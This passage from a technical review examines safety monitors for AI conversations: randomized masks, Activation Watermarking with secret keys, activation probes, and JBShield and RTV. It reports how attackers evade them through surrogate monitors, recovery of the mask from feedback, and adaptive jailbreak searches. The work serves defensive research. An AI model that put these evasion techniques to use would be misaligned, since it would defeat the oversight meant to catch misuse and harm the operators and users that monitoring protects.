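A more patient attacker could spread the code more thinly, so each installation of Anagram draws a secret random mask that divides every packet into two parts. The detector scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. Suppose a packet has 1,000 runs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the threshold is 12%. The whole packet would score 10% and pass. If the mask happens to put 80 of the unfamiliar runs in one 500-run half and 20 in the other, the halves score 16% and 4%, and the detector flags the packet. An attacker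 who does not know the mask has to make the packet look normal however it is divided.

With the mask, the average false positive rate stayed about the same, but it varied more from one mask to another. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo considered an extreme attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. Catching all such packets could mean flagging 10% to 25% of all traffic. They suggested a cascade, in which the flagged traffic goes to a slower, closely monitored server instead of being blocked.

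Their tests did not include anyone trying to discover the mask. In *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), an attacker could recover the mask by briefly sending the system chosen inputs and observing how it reacted. An attacker who knew the mask could evade the detector more easily than if there had been no mask. This is probably because dividing a packet splits some suspicious runs, so the detector never checks them whole. The paper proposes a simple countermeasure to the recovery attack, but the mask as first designed protected the detector only while attackers got no feedback.

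### A secret direction inside the model

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) start from that condition in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, which presents a monitor for conversations. They first describe a weakness of activation probes. A probe looks for a direction in the model's activations that already separates harmful text from harmless text. Anyone with the same base model can train another probe and find much the same direction, so the direction is not really secret.

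Activation Watermarking creates a new direction instead. The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction w, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point toward w when it writes text that violates the policy and away from w otherwise. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's output close to the original's. The direction w therefore signals a violation only in this copy of the model.

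To check a response, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between w and the activations h at each token:

c = (h · w) / (|h| × |w|).

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The monitor averages these values, giving later tokens more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. In an invented four-token response with similarities of −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the weighted average is 0.30, compared with a plain average of 0.20. If the weighted average exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag.

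The secret is hard to guess because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 3,600 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between two of them is about 1/√3,600, or 0.017. An attacker who follows the same recipe with a different key will get a surrogate that uses a direction unrelated to the real one.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model and knows the monitoring method and the distribution of the keys, but not the key itself. The attacker can send unlimited queries to the deployed model and has unlimited computing power for simulations, but never learns whether the monitor has raised a flag and has no access to the fine-tuned model's internals.

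The main test used two versions of an automated search for jailbreak prompts. One ignored the monitor, while the other also rewarded prompts that evaded a surrogate of the monitor. The table gives the share of harmful responses that escaped detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Search ignored the monitor | Search used a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
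| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation Watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Attacks prepared on surrogates evaded every ordinary monitor at least 79% of the time, but evaded the keyed monitor less than half as often. The probe gives the clearest comparison because it read the same layer of the model and learned from the same data as the keyed monitor, but had no key. Using a surrogate made the attack on the probe considerably more successful.

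However, the 37% figure may understate the risk. Using a surrogate seems to have made the attack on the keyed monitor less successful than ignoring the monitor did. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key does not carry over to another, but this only explains why the surrogate would not help, not why it would make the attack worse. If the two columns are comparable, an attacker would do better to skip the surrogate and escape 68% of the time. An operator should probably plan around that figure. The keyed monitor also missed between 34% and 67% of harmful responses from three other families of existing jailbreaks, none of which used knowledge of the monitor.

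The evidence that the key itself matters is stronger. Prompts that evaded one key also evaded other keys 24% to 59% of the time, whereas an attacker with the right key would always succeed. In another test, the attacker had to evade four surrogates with different keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts did so, and 6 of those (38%) also evaded a fifth key. That rate is almost the same as with one surrogate, though 16 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. Aremu and colleagues think the attacks that carry over produce answers with a weak watermark under any key.

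Even imperfect detection could deter an attacker who needs several harmful answers. If each answer has a 37% chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, the chance that five out of five escape is about 0.7%. If each has a 68% chance, it is about 15%. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that has escaped once is likely to escape again, but an attacker without feedback cannot tell which prompts escaped.

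All of this depends on attackers not seeing the monitor's results. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query it, and the history of Anagram's mask is a reason to worry about them. If a provider used the watermark to block replies, attackers could learn the monitor's result from whether a reply was blocked. Even suspending an account some time after a flag reveals something, although slowly, and the attacker loses the account.

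### What the key costs

Fine-tuning only slightly changed the model's scores on seven standard benchmarks. One rose by 0.1 points and the others fell, with the largest drop, 2.2 points, on a coding test. Replacing a leaked key is harder than with a cipher, because the provider has to fine-tune the model again and set a new threshold. This took about four hours on one graphics processor for the 7-billion-parameter model used in most of the tests, and would take much more computing power for a frontier model.

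The larger drawback, for anyone who wants a readable monitor, is that a random direction has no meaning. A reviewer can see that a response's similarity of 0.30 was above the threshold, but cannot tell from w what in the response raised it. An auditor also cannot check w for a mistaken feature, as a reader can with GAVEL's phishing rule. The training signal comes from examples that people or other models have labeled harmful, so the monitor may inherit labeling errors that inspecting the direction would not reveal.

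The provider can recover some information about why a response was flagged by assigning a separate direction to each policy and checking which one the response matches best. Aremu and colleagues tested this with 20 fictional people whose private details they had taught to a model. The monitor identified whose details a response had disclosed 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Made-up secrets are probably easier to tell apart than overlapping kinds of misuse. Even a correct match identifies only the policy, not what in the response triggered the flag.

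Secrecy also limits who can check the monitor. An outside auditor needs the key to reproduce a verdict, and anyone with the key can prepare attacks that evade the monitor. Users cannot examine the monitor. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detectors could enforce policies that users might contest, and that monitoring without clear disclosure risks becoming opaque surveillance.

Adding a secret key to a small readable monitor does little because there are so few features to choose from. If the clinical monitor secretly chose two of its four features for each conversation, there would be only six possible pairs, and a message that scored well on all four features would pass whichever pair was chosen. A key helps only when the attacker cannot satisfy every possible key at once. An operator could instead run a keyed monitor silently beside a readable one. The readable monitor would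 show why it flagged a message, and the keyed one might catch some of the people who had learned to avoid those flags. Nobody has yet tested that combination.

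## How conversation monitors have fared in tests

A good test result applies only to inputs like those tested, so the source of the harmful inputs matters. The table lists the published tests of conversation monitors in rough order of difficulty.

| Test | Source of the harmful inputs | What the attacker knew about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The same sources as the training data | Nothing |
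| New kinds of data | Sources absent from training | Nothing |
| Replayed attacks | Attacks that had fooled the model without this monitor | Nothing |
| Adaptive attacks | Attacks built or selected to get past this monitor | Its responses, its features or its full design |

The clinical monitor's results and most of GAVEL's come from held-out data.

### Held-out data

One of the most detailed held-out tests is of Iris Cyber Probe, which the company Reflection AI built to detect people using its Beam model for hacking. For every token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one of Beam's layers, compresses them into 64 features and uses those to update a running memory of 128 numbers. It then converts the memory into a harm score between 0 and 1. The probe is very small, with 349,697 parameters, but it is not interpretable, because none of the 64 features has a name and each score depends on everything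 earlier in the conversation.

Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on 6,282 sessions, most of which show an AI agent working with software tools. A language-model judge had divided the sessions into segments, such as a single request or action, and labeled each segment harmful or harmless. The team set the alarm thresholds on separate data so that at most 5% of harmless sessions would raise an alarm, then repeated the test with a limit of 1%. For comparison, the language model Kimi K3 read the text of each segment and everything before it.

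| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, the probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful part of a session, but hardly better at telling which sessions contain harm. Finding the harmful part helps an operator who wants to interrupt the model partway through, but matters less to one who only needs a list of sessions to review. At the stricter setting, the probe does better than Kimi K3 at both tasks.

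The probe's false alarms on segments occurred mostly in sessions that contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless segments in those sessions and 0.8% of the segments in wholly harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged segments, many appeared to be harmful, so the judge may have mislabeled them. The same judging procedure had labeled the probe's training data, about a million examples, so the probe could learn the judge's labeling patterns. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each segment.

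### New kinds of data

Alfano and colleagues also trained a version of the probe only on attacks that their own automated system had generated. They scored it with a variant of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%, on which guessing still scores 0.5. On sessions from real deployment and outside vendors, the probe scored 0.698, while a version trained on a similar amount of data that included such sessions scored 0.836. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, reports a similar problem with text length, as probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones.

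The full Iris probe had mixed results on outside data. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, though Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On isolated requests, which look quite different from long agent sessions, the probe detected 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 75.5% and flagged 2.9%, and at low false positive rates the language models did better overall.

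Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* is the broadest test of this kind. Performance dropped on average on unfamiliar collections, but the size of the drop varied widely between them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of one collection of harmful requests and 43% of another. The detection rate for one set of attacks hidden in an agent's tool results was 99% with Llama and zero with the smallest model tested. An operator could not have predicted either figure from the ordinary test, where every model's AUROC was above 0.99.

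Fomin's readable features help explain the drop. A separate classifier using these features correctly identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin also found 14 shortcuts among Llama's 50 most important features. Six of them fired at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a designer who chose features by that difference, as Qwen-Scope's team did, might well have kept them.

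Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, but the probe's AUROC changed by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Ozmen and Majumdar got a similar result when they removed the number of turns from their classifiers. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

Classifiers that used readable features sometimes performed worse than those that used raw activations. On Llama, the readable-feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.838 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.912 for the raw-activation classifier. On Gemma 3 27B, the readable-feature classifier did better, with 76% accuracy compared with 68%. Neither readable-feature classifier was small enough for a person to read in full; the Llama version chose from about 131,000 features.

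The features can still help a reviewer understand a single alarm. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a blog post about the same research, lists some that fired on an invented role-play prompt asking for help with a bomb. One detects questions about making dangerous chemicals or explosives, and another requests for the AI to act as a robot. A third, which explains much less, detects chats in which an assistant gives incorrect or possibly harmful answers. Zenity Labs concedes that many features fire at once and that some are hard to interpret. It also considers the classifier's false positive rate too high to use the classifier alone, and recommends making it part of a cascade.

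### Specialized monitors and general models

Fomin ran three other monitors on the same prompts. Two were specialized models from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B itself, asked to judge each prompt. The probe's figures are for the stricter of two thresholds, on collections it was not trained on.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
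| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

None of the four is best at everything. The judge's results depended heavily on how Fomin worded its instructions. Across four wordings, it detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and the wording that reached 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

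General-purpose language models had shown a clearer advantage over specialized monitoring products in BELLS, a 2025 benchmark in which leading language models were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Two of the products detected none of the plainly worded questions in some highly dangerous categories. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those two because they are designed to detect jailbreaks and hidden instructions, not harmful subjects.

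Some products also flagged any prompt that used a known jailbreak template, even when the question inside was about making hot chocolate. Critics objected that such false alarms hardly matter because ordinary users don't use jailbreaks. They wanted to know how many very harmful questions a monitor catches among those the model would answer, at a low false positive rate on real traffic. The reply was that fiction writers, for example, may use elaborate scenarios for harmless purposes. This dispute does not affect the ranking, because the benchmark's score left out harmless questions in jailbreak templates. But the score also did not measure the catch rate the critics wanted, and the products and models date from early 2025.

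BELLS also found that language models often answered questions they had themselves classified as harmful. A model can therefore be useful as a monitor of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now uses Claude in this way. After each reply, the system asks the model for a short assessment of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't count misuse that both missed. However, Anthropic says self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

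This weakens the cost argument for a small monitor. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Assessments should also improve with each new model. But the model also reads the attacker's messages, and the reported rates do not show how accurate its assessment remains when those messages are written to influence it.

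### Replayed attacks

For a harder test of the Iris probe, Alfano and colleagues used attacks from Shade, an automated red-teaming agent made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had attacked Beam with no probe in place, adjusting its attempts based on Beam's responses. Of its 15,507 attempts at 88 harmful tasks, 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. The team then replayed the successful attacks and checked which ones the probe would have flagged at the 5% setting.

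The probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attempts before Beam's answer began and another 24 during the answer. It missed the other 87, which were 0.56% of all attempts. If an operator could act only on alarms raised before the answer, that share would be 0.72%.

The results look less reassuring when counted by task. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 tasks. The probe failed to flag at least one success on 16 of those. Monitoring cut successful attempts by 93% but the number of achievable tasks by only 79%. The 79% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one good answer.

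Shade had selected attacks that got past Beam's own safeguards. It received no feedback from the probe, so it did not select for attacks that the probe would miss. The 0.56% therefore estimates how well the probe would intercept attackers who don't know it is there or can't tell when it has flagged them. Alfano and colleagues state that the replay does not measure adaptation to the deployed probe.

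### Attackers who adapt

Detection usually falls when attackers use the monitor to select their attempts, sometimes to almost nothing, as it did for the ordinary probe in Aremu and colleagues' experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's cascade held up better, but the people attacking it had no copy of its probe.

Two studies from 2026 gave the attacker full access, including to the internals of the monitored model. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested several existing detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. One of them, HiddenDetect, raises an alarm when the model's internal state is similar enough to a direction associated with refusals. The team also tested its own detector, MTK, which tracks how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbors change from layer to layer.

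The other study, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), is the closest published equivalent to an adaptive test of a readable monitor. Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield, a detector that scores each prompt for toxicity and for resemblance to a jailbreak, and flags it only if both scores exceed their thresholds. They then built a replacement called RTV, which takes 15 measurements of similarity to the refusal direction, at several layers and positions in the text, and flags unusual combinations.

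| Detector | Tested by | Result against an attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Designers of MTK | 78% to 90% of attacks succeeded without detection, depending on the model |
| JBShield | Designers of RTV | 46% succeeded without detection on average, 53% at worst |
| MTK | Its own designers | Detected 85% of attacks on one model |
| RTV | Its own designers | At most 7% succeeded |

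In both studies, the detector that held up was the testers' own. They may have built better detectors, but they also had less reason to keep looking for an attack that would defeat their own.

JBShield's test results are a reason for caution. Its designers tested it against an attack modified to affect its two scores and reported that the attack succeeded 0% of the time. A more carefully designed attack by Derya and Sunar later succeeded 46% of the time on the same model, Llama-3-8B. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples did not remove the weakness. A version that also intervenes in the model did better, but attacks still succeeded up to 31% of the time.

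In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that test results for language models that monitor AI agents also depend on the choice of attack. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A low miss rate may therefore reflect weak attacks.

JBShield's rule is as readable as GAVEL's, and an attacker can likewise defeat it by suppressing one of its two scores. The scores are not readable, since each measures how closely the model's activations match a direction learned from examples. RTV is also small, with only 15 features, but it did better. Derya and Sunar plausibly suggest that this is because an attacker must weaken the model's tendency to refuse in order to get an answer, which disturbs the pattern that RTV checks. If they are right, that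 pattern works somewhat like a conserved feature. They do not claim that it is inherently hard to disguise, and the best attack they found on RTV used 13 times as much computation as the one on JBShield.

In November 2026, Mitra added a note to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) saying that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's experimental results are not supported. Its report that a probe on Llama caught 65% of attacks selected to evade it should therefore not count as evidence. Mitra exempted the paper's theoretical argument that a defense which intervenes only when the model's state at one layer departs from a harmless pattern cannot stop an attack whose state fits that pattern. Wagner and Soto made much the same point about traces of system calls.

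No published test appears to have given attackers the feature list of a readable conversation monitor, such as the clinical monitor, SafetyAnalyst or GAVEL, and measured how often they then evaded it. The JBShield experiment doesn't show how much the feature list alone helps attackers, because its attacker also had the model's weights, which users of a hosted model don't have, and could calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the scores. To measure the effect of the list alone, researchers would have to give two groups of attackers the same harmful tasks, give the list to only one group, and check that the answers each group obtained were still useful.
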